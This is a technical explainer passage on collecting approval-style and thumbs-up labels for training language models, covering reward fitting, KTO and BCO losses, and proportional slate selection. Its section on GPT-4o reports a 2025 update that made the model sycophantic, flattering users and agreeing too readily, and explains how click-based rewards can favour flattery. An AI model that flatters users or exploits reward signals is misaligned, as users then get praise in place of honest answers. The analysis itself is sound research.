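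People mark more names on longer lists, but usually a smaller share of the list. Voters may be rationing their marks or judging candidates against the best on offer, or long lists may contain more fringe candidates. Comparing the two St. Louis races avoids some differences between elections because they took place on the same day with largely the same voters, but the offices and candidates still differed.

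The number of winners may also affect how many options people approve. Fargo voters approved more candidates when filling two commission seats than when choosing one mayor from a list of the same length. Annotators might likewise approve more responses if they know that a developer will keep several.

None of these elections was a direct test of the list's effect. To test it, researchers would have to show randomly chosen people the same options with and without an extra one and count how many marks on the original options change.

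There is more direct evidence for model responses, though it concerns ratings. In one part of *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers used the same 1-to-7 scale to collect scores for responses shown individually and in pairs. The two sets of scores disagreed about which response in a pair was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they can see a competing response.

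Seeing other responses can change the standard an annotator applies, but it can also make the judgment better informed. In Tamber and colleagues' privacy study, it helped annotators notice omissions. Asking annotators to ignore the other responses would remove both effects.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* also compared individual ratings with direct choices between two responses. The preferences inferred from the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. The human annotators tended to give higher ratings to denser responses, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two responses.

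Many of these inconsistencies must involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other, rather than a reversed choice. If every judgment picked one of two winners, even random answers would disagree only half the time, not in 60% of cases. Approval marks would produce more ties than a seven-point scale. Suppose an annotator rates two responses 5 and 6 but prefers the first when comparing them. The approvals contradict the comparison if the approval threshold is 6, since only the second response gets a mark, but not if it is 5, since both do.

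People are also inconsistent when they repeat the same task, which explains part of the disagreement between formats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this inconsistency for responses that drew on stored information about a user. Participants compared two responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

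To see what this implies, suppose there are no ties and each judgment matches a person's settled preference with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two judgments then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.68 when $q=0.8$. Two formats that measured exactly the same preference, each with this much noise, would still disagree 32% of the time. The disagreement between ratings and comparisons is considerably higher, so the change of format probably does affect people's judgments. The tasks and annotators differed between the studies, however, and both measures are affected by ties, so the gap of nearly 30 points is only a rough guide.

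Strong preferences may be more stable. Participants who had first called a response "much better" chose the same side again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better", but with only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, chance could easily produce this difference. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing models. If the difference is real, annotators should also repeat their approvals reliably for responses far above or below their thresholds, but often change their minds about responses near the threshold.

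Little evidence so far suggests that yes-or-no judgments are more reliable than comparisons. In the privacy data, annotators agreed less about faults than about preferences after correction for chance agreement, though agreement on overall acceptability might be higher or lower.

### From voters to annotators

Some findings about voters should also apply to annotators. Voters of many backgrounds can fill in an approval ballot with almost no errors. However, they disagree about how much praise a mark implies, and many don't mark options they consider merely acceptable. Developers can reduce both problems by stating a standard for approval and giving examples that do and don't meet it.

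Other findings depend on circumstances that annotators don't share, such as the fear of helping a rival. Voters also cast ballots months or years apart, while an annotator may fill in hundreds in the course of the work. With that many ballots, the developer can measure the annotator's leniency and consistency, but the annotator may become tired or careless.

Evidence about speed transfers especially poorly to annotation. In a trial of the 2007 French ballot at a university restaurant, participants spent no more than three minutes on the whole process, although the sheet asked them to grade and approve a full field of presidential candidates. But they already knew most of the candidates from the news, whereas annotators have to read each response before judging it. With nine responses to read, making nine yes-or-no decisions instead of a full ranking might save only a small part of the total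 time. That would fit Whitfill and Slocum's finding that stating a price took labelers only slightly longer than making a comparison.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned annotators to approval ballots or comparisons on the same model responses, then measured time, agreement and consistency. Such a study would need to give both groups equal reading time or include reading in the time it measures. It would also have to repeat far more than 75 judgments in each format. Researchers would need about 650 repeated judgments per format to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in self-agreement from 68% to 75%, and more if each annotator supplied many of them.

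## Training a reward model or a policy on approvals

A developer can use approval ballots on model responses to fit a reward model, as with comparisons, or to train the policy directly. We start with the same idealized case as for comparisons, in which each response has its own freely adjustable score.

### From approval share to reward

The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is binary cross-entropy, which also forms the second half of the joint loss for combined ballots. If $s(y)$ of $n$ annotators approve response $y$, its contribution to the loss is

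$$-s(y)\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big)-\big(n-s(y)\big)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big).$$

Approvals pull the score up and rejections pull it down. The two balance when $\sigma(r(y))=s(y)/n$, which gives

$$r(y)=\log\frac{s(y)}{n-s(y)}.$$

The reward is therefore the log-odds that a random annotator approves the response. It rises with $s(y)$, so the fit ranks responses by approval score, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by Borda score. A response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses, so adding a near-copy doesn't change the existing rewards as long as annotators mark the existing responses as before.

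With log-odds, the same change in approval rate changes the reward more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% approval adds 0.41 to the reward, but going from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. If everyone approves a response, as all eleven annotators do with C when they also mark their second choice, no finite reward is best. The developer must then either penalize large rewards or add one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection to every response, which gives C a reward of $\log 12$, or 2.48.

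### From reward to policy

Training multiplies each response's probability under the base model by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With the log-odds reward, this factor is the odds of approval raised to the power $\beta$. Suppose the eleven annotators approve only their favorites, and the base model gives each response a probability of one third.

| Response | Approvals | Reward | Probability at $\beta=1$ | Probability at $\beta=5$ |
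|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 11 | −0.18 | 51% | 87% |
| B | 4 of 11 | −0.56 | 35% | 13% |
| C | 2 of 11 | −1.50 | 14% | 0.1% |

A leads B by only one approval, but at $\beta=5$ the policy gives the argument in favor 87% of the time to users who ask whether the city should close its center to cars. The four annotators who approve only B would get a response they accept 13% of the time, down from 35% at $\beta=1$, while the chance that a random annotator approves the policy's response rises only from 39% to 44%. Counting all annotators equally can therefore still produce a policy that mostly serves one group. For the prompt about a chemical reaction, concentrating on A would make more sense, because the developer wants the explanation most likely to be correct.

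The scale of the reward matters as well as the order. If the developer used the approval share $s(y)/n$ as the reward instead of its log-odds, A would still rank first, but at $\beta=5$ its probability would be only 53%, with 34% for B and 14% for C.

Adding near-copies of an answer to the ballot doesn't change the rewards or the policy, but repetition in the base model can still affect the policy. If the base model often produces the answer in many different wordings, their probabilities add up, and training multiplies the total.

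### Sparse ballots, strict annotators and hard prompts

In real annotation projects, different people judge different responses. Suppose ten lenient annotators see response Y and eight approve it, while ten strict annotators see response Z and five approve it. A plain share puts Y ahead. To correct for this, a developer can give each annotator an offset $t_i$ that measures strictness:

$$\Pr(i\text{ approves }y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-t_i\big).$$

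If the lenient annotators have an offset of −1 and the strict ones have an offset of +1, the fitted reward is higher for Z (1.00) than for Y (0.39).

The developer can estimate the offsets only if annotators' lists overlap or responses are assigned to annotators at random. Otherwise, a good response shown to ordinary annotators looks the same as an ordinary response shown to lenient ones. If every annotator judges every response, the offsets don't change how responses rank. The best-fitting reward for $y$ then satisfies $\sum_i\sigma(r(y)-t_i)=s(y)$, and the left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with more approvals still gets a higher reward.

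Prompts also differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators approve two responses to an easy prompt at rates of 85% and 75%, and two responses to a hard one at 25% and 15%. A reward model that predicts 50% for everything has an average loss of 0.693. If it learns only that the first prompt is easy and the second hard, the loss falls to 0.500. Also learning which response is better on each prompt lowers it only to 0.493. About 96% of the possible improvement therefore comes from learning prompt difficulty, which has no effect on the policy because the policy depends only on gaps between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons within a prompt avoid this problem because difficulty cancels out.

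A reward model with shared parameters can rank responses in the wrong order when trained on approvals, as it can when trained on comparisons. Suppose its reward is a linear function of length alone, and 40% of annotators approve a short response, 90% approve a medium one and 50% approve a long one. The best-fitting line slopes slightly upward, so the long response gets the highest reward. This can happen even if everyone who approves the long response also approves the medium one and likes it better.

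An AI model asked to fill in missing marks may give too many responses the same mark. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve AI judges rate single responses and found that most scores bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave both responses the same score in over 40% of the pairs where GPT-4 preferred one. Yes-or-no marks would probably tie even more often. The researchers also tried replacing the rating with the probability that the judge would answer "yes" when asked whether a response was good. This picked the preferred response at least as accurately as a ten-point rating did, but it tracked the level of people's ratings less well. It also measures one judge's confidence, not the share of people who would approve.

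### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because a policy's probabilities already imply a reward,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. DPO then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between two implied rewards. Two methods apply the same idea to single responses labeled good or bad.

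The first is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose in *KTO*. It takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For one labeled response, the loss is

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\hat r(x,y)-z)\big] & \text{if the label is good},\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(z-\hat r(x,y))\big] & \text{if the label is bad}.\end{cases}$$

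Training lowers the loss by moving the implied reward of good responses above the reference point $z$ and that of bad responses below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of label counts. (Ethayarajh and colleagues write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here, so their usual setting of 0.1 means $\beta=10$.)

In theory, $z$ is the average implied reward of the responses that the current policy would give to the prompt. If a crude change to the policy raised the implied reward of a good response and $z$ by the same amount, the loss would not improve. Computing this average would require constantly sampling new responses, so KTO estimates it from a small batch of training examples. It matches each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO treats $z$ as a constant when updating the policy.

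KTO combines conflicting labels differently from cross-entropy. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators approve a response, both weights are 1, and $t=\hat r-z$. The average loss is

$$p\,\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)+(1-p)\,\sigma(t)=p-(2p-1)\,\sigma(t).$$

If $p$ is above one half, a higher $t$ is always better, and if $p$ is below one half, a lower $t$ is. If each response's score can vary freely and the reference point is fixed, KTO would therefore push a response with 51% approval as far up as one with 99%. It applies a majority vote to each response separately and ignores the size of the majority, much as training on majority labels does with comparisons.

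The weights are meant to balance the dataset, but they also set the approval share above which training pushes a response up rather than down. This threshold is $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. When the eleven annotators approve only their favorites, all three responses have approval shares below one half, so training with equal weights pushes them all down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good labels 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. The example has 11 approvals and 22 rejections, so $\lambda_D$ should be two to three times $\lambda_U$. The threshold is then between 25% and 33%, and training pushes A and B up and C down.

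Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's support for the majority an advantage when feedback is noisy. They prove that a policy trained with DPO can still favor the response a minority prefers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, but the base model produces $b$ nine times as often. At $\beta=1$, the best DPO policy still produces $b$ six times as often, whereas a KTO update increases the odds of $a$. At the usual $\beta=0.1$, however, DPO also favors $a$, unless the base model produces $b$ more than 58 times as often. They also warn that many theories of fairness reject always siding with the majority.

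### Binary Classifier Optimization

The second method keeps the cross-entropy loss. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat the policy as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. Their method (BCO) uses the loss

$$\begin{cases}-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\delta\big) & \text{if the label is good},\\[2pt] -\log\sigma\big(\delta-\hat r(x,y)\big) & \text{if the label is bad},\end{cases}$$

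where the reference point $\delta$ lies halfway between the average implied reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones. A moving average keeps it stable during training.

They justify the loss by relating it to DPO. For any numbers $u$ and $v$,

$$(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{-v})=1+e^{-(u+v)}+e^{-u}+e^{-v}>1+e^{-(u+v)}.$$

The sum $-\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(v)$ is always greater than $-\log\sigma(u+v)$. When $u=\hat r(x,y^+)-\delta$ and $v=\delta-\hat r(x,y^-)$, the sum is the two BCO terms for a good and a bad response, and $-\log\sigma(u+v)$ is the DPO loss for the pair, so if the BCO loss is small, the DPO loss must be small too.

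The reference point $\delta$ tightens this bound. Suppose the good response has an implied reward of 6 and the bad one 4. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between them, so it is 0.13. With $\delta=0$, the BCO loss is 4.02, almost all of it from the bad response, even though the policy already ranks the two correctly. With $\delta=5$, the midpoint of the two rewards, the BCO loss falls to 0.63. Jung and colleagues prove that the midpoint minimizes the extra terms $e^{-u}+e^{-v}$.

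The two methods also treat surprising labels differently. If annotators approve a response whose implied reward is 4 below the reference point, BCO gives the example a weight of 0.98 in the update, while KTO gives it only 0.018. KTO's low weight helps if such labels are mistakes, but on the prompt about closing the city center, they may be the honest labels of people whose views the policy doesn't yet reflect.

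BCO would recover the log-odds of approval, up to a constant, if the implied reward for each response could be set independently. But a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so its implied rewards cannot be fully independent. If annotators reject every listed response to a prompt, the policy can make all of them less likely only by moving probability to text that nobody has judged, which may be better or worse.

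The single $\delta$ also does not account for differences between prompts. In an earlier version of the paper, Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from ratings and found that some kinds of task received far fewer thumbs-up than others. They trained a classifier to predict from the prompt alone how likely a thumbs-up was, and gave rejections less weight on prompts where approval was rare. The 2025 version leaves out this reweighting. In a test with StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model, the win rate against responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the reference point added, and 16.2% with the reweighting as well.

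### Splitting pairs does not make approvals

Most tests of these methods take pairwise comparisons, label the winner of each pair good and the loser bad, and discard the pairing. A response's share of good labels is the share of comparisons it won, which is its Borda score if its rivals were a random sample. Among the eleven annotators, C wins 13 of its 22 comparisons, while A and B each win 10 of theirs. Training with cross-entropy on these labels ranks C first with A and B tied, just as the Bradley-Terry fit does. If the annotators instead fill in approval ballots and mark only their favorites, cross-entropy ranks A first. Experiments on labels derived from pairs can therefore show which loss trains better models, but not whether approvals or comparisons are a better way to combine annotators' judgments.

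Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly used split pairs. In one experiment they trained a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model. The table gives accuracy on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
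| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |
| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |

KTO's advantage is large on mathematics and reasoning and negligible on the other two tests. The version with one response per prompt kept most of this advantage with half the data, so KTO doesn't need both responses in a pair. However, the labels in this version still came from comparisons.

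A second experiment used human preferences from the OpenAssistant dataset to train Mistral-7B. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses 60.0% of the time after DPO, 65.2% after KTO and 63.1% after KTO with one response per prompt, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. KTO also beat DPO on Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters that had no earlier fine-tuning, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion. On the Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly.

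Jung and colleagues got less favorable results for KTO. They trained two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on split pairs from the UltraFeedback and Capybara datasets, and GPT-4o judged the responses. KTO generally did worse than DPO, while BCO did about as well as DPO. They blame KTO's rule that the reference point cannot fall below zero. As training moves the policy away from the base model, the average implied reward of ordinary responses becomes negative, and they argue that keeping the reference point at zero limits how much the policy improves.

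The choice of settings may explain part of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues varied only the number of training passes between methods, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO works best with a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's rate in most of their own comparisons. The two teams also disagree about the shape of the loss. Giving KTO a logarithmic loss like BCO's lowered its mathematics score by 11 points, but BCO combines that loss with a different reference point.

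### Labels that don't come from pairs

In the experiment closest to training on approvals, Jung and colleagues used HelpSteer2, which has two responses per prompt and a helpfulness score for each. For KTO and BCO, they labeled a response good if it scored 4 and bad if it scored 3 or less. For DPO, they treated the higher-scored response as the winner and dropped ties. They restricted all three methods to the same prompts. BCO beat DPO with all four models, while KTO beat DPO only with the two smaller ones.

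These labels work like approvals with a strict common threshold. When two responses score 3 and 1, the labels show that neither is good, which DPO never learns, but not which is better. BCO still outperformed DPO, which suggests that information about whether each response is good can be more useful than information about which is better. But the experiment compares two ways of simplifying the same scores. Annotators who filled in approval ballots directly might choose other thresholds, and dropping tied pairs removed the prompts on which both responses had the top score.

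Later work extends these methods to new kinds of models and labels. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) applies KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage in parallel instead of writing it word by word. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time with one dataset and 62.3% with UltraFeedback. These figures compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so they don't show whether training on comparisons would have worked better. The researchers note that each update takes less computation because it processes one response instead of two.

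In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labeled a user's own past writing good and other people's writing bad. They object that BCO's reference point drifts toward the more common label if the developer averages all rewards in a batch. If 90% of the texts are labeled bad, with an average implied reward of −1, and the rest are labeled good, with an average of +1, the pooled average is −0.8, whereas the midpoint between the two averages is 0. They track the two averages separately. They also correct for other people's texts containing much that the user would like, and they report consistently better results than earlier methods. But the method personalizes a model without collecting any approvals, since the labels depend on who wrote a text, not on whether the user approved or rejected it.

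### Pass-or-fail labels for video

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of yes-or-no judgments among these studies, covering 250,000 training videos and another 50,000 test videos from other generators. Annotators watched one generated video at a time and marked it pass or fail on physical plausibility, absence of deformed people or objects, and match with the prompt.

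Five annotators also judged a subset in both formats. They agreed 77% of the time on pass-or-fail judgments and 55% of the time on comparisons. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.49 and 0.35, respectively. This is stronger evidence for pass-or-fail judgments than any study of text has provided, though it comes from few annotators, and checking a video for a sixth finger is a more clearly defined task than deciding whether an essay is acceptable.

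Lian and colleagues didn't train their final reward model on the labels with cross-entropy. They turned the labels back into pairs, in which any video that passed beats any video that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. In the idealized case, this gives the same rewards as cross-entropy. If videos $i$ and $j$ pass with independent probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, then $i$ passes while $j$ fails with probability $p_i(1-p_j)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p_j(1-p_i)$. The Bradley-Terry fit sets the gap between their rewards at

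$$\log\frac{p_i(1-p_j)}{p_j(1-p_i)}=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},$$

which is exactly the difference between their log-odds. Pairing across prompts therefore also keeps the differences in difficulty that pairing within a prompt would remove.

The researchers added pairs in which both videos passed and trained the reward model to treat them as ties. Without these ties, it may give a few passing videos very high scores because of an irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to exploit. The researchers trained the generator HunyuanVideo against several versions of the reward model and measured how realistic the people in its videos looked and how well they moved.

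| Reward model's training | Accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Pairs | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pairs and ties | 78.3–78.5% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| Pairs, ties and cross-entropy | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 76.0% | not tested | not tested |

Adding cross-entropy hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but made the trained generator worse. Lian and colleagues think cross-entropy pushes scores toward two values, pass and fail, which narrows the gap between good and bad videos. A narrower gap can't fully explain the result, because their training method divides the rewards in each group of videos by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking. Losing finer distinctions within each class could still do harm. So developers should judge a reward model trained on approvals by the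 policy it produces as well as its accuracy.

### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, which gives their developers a large and cheap supply of yes-or-no labels. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses these reactions when teaching its models to follow its behavior guidelines.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI initially assessed that each change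 had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI also wrote that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its first statement, OpenAI had also said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

This account shows a weakness in how the company checked the update. Before a release, OpenAI tests a new model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-up will also have a better thumbs-up rate in this test. The account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so it doesn't prove that training on reactions causes sycophancy.

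### Why a reaction is not a ballot

On an approval ballot, a developer asks every annotator about every listed response. With thumbs, users decide whether to react at all. Suppose a share $p(y)$ of users are satisfied with response $y$, satisfied users click thumbs-up with probability $c_+(y)$, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down with probability $c_-(y)$. Cross-entropy on the clicks then gives

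$$r(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}+\log\frac{c_+(y)}{c_-(y)}.$$

The first term is the reward that a full ballot would give. The second depends only on who clicks. If it were the same for every response to a prompt, it would cancel in the policy. But suppose a plain answer and a flattering one satisfy equally many users, and the flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to click. The flattering answer's reward is then 0.69 higher, and at $\beta=5$ training multiplies its odds against the plain answer by 32. Collecting more clicks would not remove this bias.

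Users also judge responses to their own questions, often before they can find out whether the advice was good. An annotator can instead check a response written for someone else against a stated standard. Someone who asked for feedback on their business plan has a reason to enjoy praise, which an annotator doesn't share. People who use a chatbot all day can click far more often than occasional users, so a plain count of reactions gives their opinions more weight.

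A developer could get closer to a ballot by asking a random sample of users for an explicit yes or no on a randomly chosen response and counting each user equally. If nearly everyone answered, the second term in the formula would almost disappear. Users would still be judging advice they hadn't tried, so the developer would need to ask some of them again later.

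## Choosing a set of responses in proportion to support

A policy trained on approval scores can give most users one group's favorite. Developers who can keep several responses can instead divide the places among the groups. A chatbot might show three answers side by side, or a training team might sample 50 responses to a prompt and keep ten for further training. A company might want a small set of models that together suit most of its users. Each case means choosing a slate of $k$ options from a longer list. The theorems below come from research on electing committees, and the measurements come from city budget votes. Only the work on leaderboards and sets of reward models deals directly with AI.

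### When one group fills every place

The simplest rule selects the $k$ responses with the most approvals. Suppose $k = 3$, six annotators approve $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and three others approve $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. Each $a$ has six approvals and each $b$ has three, so the rule selects all three $a$'s, and a third of the annotators approve none of the selected responses. The result would be the same if the annotators were split 51 to 49.

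*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) uses a similar example to show that representing as many voters as possible can also be disproportionate. Three candidates are chosen by 100 voters, of whom 66 approve $a$, $b$ and $c$, 33 approve only $d$, and one approves only $e$. Choosing the three most approved candidates leaves 34 voters without a candidate they approve. The slate $\{a,d,e\}$ gives every voter an approved candidate, but one voter gets as many places as the 66. The slate $\{a,b,d\}$ gives two of the three places to the 66, who are about two thirds of the voters, and the other place to the 33.

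Whether the slate should include a response for the three annotators who approve the $b$'s depends on the prompt. If the $b$'s argue against closing the city center, a good case exists for showing one. If they explain a chemical reaction and share a misconception, a proportional rule reserves a third of the slate for a wrong explanation. That may still be useful when an expert will check the shortlist, since the minority is sometimes right, but not when the slate goes straight into training.

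Approval ballots also don't show what annotators think of the responses they leave unmarked. The six may be indifferent to $b_1$ or find it dangerous, and proportional rules treat both cases alike. A developer who wants to exclude some responses regardless of how many people approve them has to remove them before the count.

### Three levels of representation

With $n$ annotators and $k$ places, $n/k$ annotators are enough to deserve one place, provided that they agree on a response. Theorists have turned this idea into three conditions on a slate:

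- *Justified representation (JR).* If at least $n/k$ annotators all approve some response, at least one of them approves a response on the slate.
- *Proportional justified representation (PJR).* If at least $\ell n/k$ annotators have at least $\ell$ approved responses in common, the slate contains at least $\ell$ responses that one or more of them approve.
- *Extended justified representation (EJR).* For the same groups, at least one member approves $\ell$ or more responses on the slate.

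PJR and EJR must hold for every whole number $\ell$ from 1 to $k$. EJR implies PJR, which implies JR.

In the example with nine annotators, $n/k$ is 3. The slate of three $a$'s fails JR because the three annotators who approve the $b$'s get nothing. The slate $\{a_1,b_1,b_2\}$ meets JR but fails PJR because the six who approve the $a$'s deserve two places and have one. Now suppose three of the six also approve a response $p$ and the other three also approve $q$. The slate $\{p,q,b_1\}$ meets PJR because the six together approve two of its members. It fails EJR because each of the six approves only one member, whereas all six would approve two members of $\{a_1,a_2,b_1\}$.

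All three conditions protect only groups whose ballots overlap enough. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) proposes a stronger version of EJR called EJR+. It forbids any slate that leaves out a response $c$ when at least $\ell n/k$ annotators each approve $c$ but fewer than $\ell$ responses on the slate. Suppose there are two places and two annotators, one who approves $c_1$ and $c_2$ and one who approves $c_1$ and $c_3$. EJR allows the slate $\{c_2,c_3\}$, because the annotators have only one approved response in common and so don't count as a group that deserves two. EJR+ requires $c_1$, which both approve. The paper also defines PJR+, a similar strengthening of PJR.

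EJR+ is also much easier to check than EJR or PJR. For each omitted response and each $\ell$, a developer counts the annotators who approve that response but approve fewer than $\ell$ members of the slate. Checking EJR or PJR is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large inputs.

*An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Dong and Peters, May 2026) gives a less practical reason to prefer the stronger versions of these conditions. It shows that under PJR and EJR, an extra approval for a response already on the slate can turn a fair slate into an unfair one. Suppose four annotators fill six places. The first two approve $c_1$ and $c_2$, the first also approves $c_3$, and the other two approve $c_4$ to $c_7$. The slate without $c_2$ meets EJR. If the second annotator now approves $c_3$ as well, the first two have three responses in common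 and deserve three places. Only two of those responses are on the slate, so it no longer meets EJR, even though the second annotator approves more of it than before.

Dong and Peters prove that PJR+ is the weakest condition that avoids this and meets three other mild requirements. One of these is that when annotators divide into parties with separate lists, each party gets at least its share of the places, rounded down. EJR+ follows if we also assume that an annotator cares only about how many approved responses are on the slate, not which ones. This assumption is reasonable for members of a parliament but doubtful for language model responses, where a second wording of the same answer may be worth almost nothing to someone who has read the first.

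### Groups just below the threshold

The conditions can rule out very little when groups are slightly too small. Suppose each of the eleven annotators approves only their favorite response, so A has five approvals, B four and C two, and a developer wants two responses. A group needs at least 5.5 annotators to be entitled to a response, and no group is that large. Even EJR+ therefore allows the slate $\{B,C\}$, which leaves out A, the most approved response.

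Becker and Frank (2025), in *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting*, study how low the threshold can go. Earlier work showed that some slate always meets EJR+ even if every group larger than $n/(k+1)$ deserves a place, and larger groups deserve proportionally more. For the eleven annotators, that threshold is 3.67, so A and B must both be on the slate. On many lists the threshold can be lower, but finding the lowest one that works is NP-hard.

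The lowest threshold is also not always the best aim. In one of Becker and Frank's examples, a company has four locations with five people each. Everyone approves a representative of their location, and the manager, salesperson and engineer at each location also approve a company-wide representative of their role. Choosing three location representatives leaves all five people at the fourth location unrepresented. Becker and Frank prefer the three role representatives because then no unrepresented group that agrees on a candidate has more than two members, but this slate leaves eight people unrepresented.

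### Proportional approval voting

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed proportional approval voting (PAV) in the 1890s. Each annotator contributes 1 to a slate's score for the first response they approve on it, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The score of slate $W$ is

$$\text{PAV}(W)=\sum_{i}\Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{|A_i\cap W|}\Big),$$

where $A_i$ is the set that annotator $i$ approves, and annotators who approve nothing on the slate contribute zero. The slate with the highest score wins.

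| Slate | From the six | From the three | PAV score | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three $a$'s | 11 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Two $a$'s, one $b$ | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| One $a$, two $b$'s | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Three $b$'s | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9 |

PAV gives the last place in the set to the smaller group because a first $b$ adds 3 points, whereas a third $a$ would add 6/3 = 2.

PAV always satisfies EJR+, and the proof shows why the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Suppose a slate of $k$ responses violates EJR+ by omitting a response $c$. Then at least $\ell n/k$ annotators approve $c$, and each of them approves fewer than $\ell$ responses on the slate, so adding $c$ raises the score by at least $\tfrac{\ell n}{k}\cdot\tfrac1\ell=\tfrac nk$. The slate now has $k+1$ responses, so one must be removed. If an annotator approves $t>0$ of them, removing any one of those $t$ lowers that annotator's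 contribution to the score by $1/t$, so the $t$ possible losses add up to 1. Over all annotators, the losses from removing each of the $k+1$ responses add up to at most $n$, so there is a response whose removal lowers the score by at most $n/(k+1)$. This is less than $n/k$, so the swap raises the score, and the original slate did not have the highest score.

*Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* proved in 2014 that finding the slate with the highest PAV score is NP-hard. This hardly matters for short lists, since there are only 84 ways to choose three responses out of nine, but there are about ten billion ways to choose ten out of 50. A developer can instead start from any slate and swap responses to repair violations of EJR+. Each such swap raises the score by at least $n/(k(k+1))$, and the score cannot exceed $n(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k)$. With ten places, the developer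 therefore needs at most 322 swaps to reach a slate that meets EJR+, however many annotators there are, though that slate may not have the highest PAV score.

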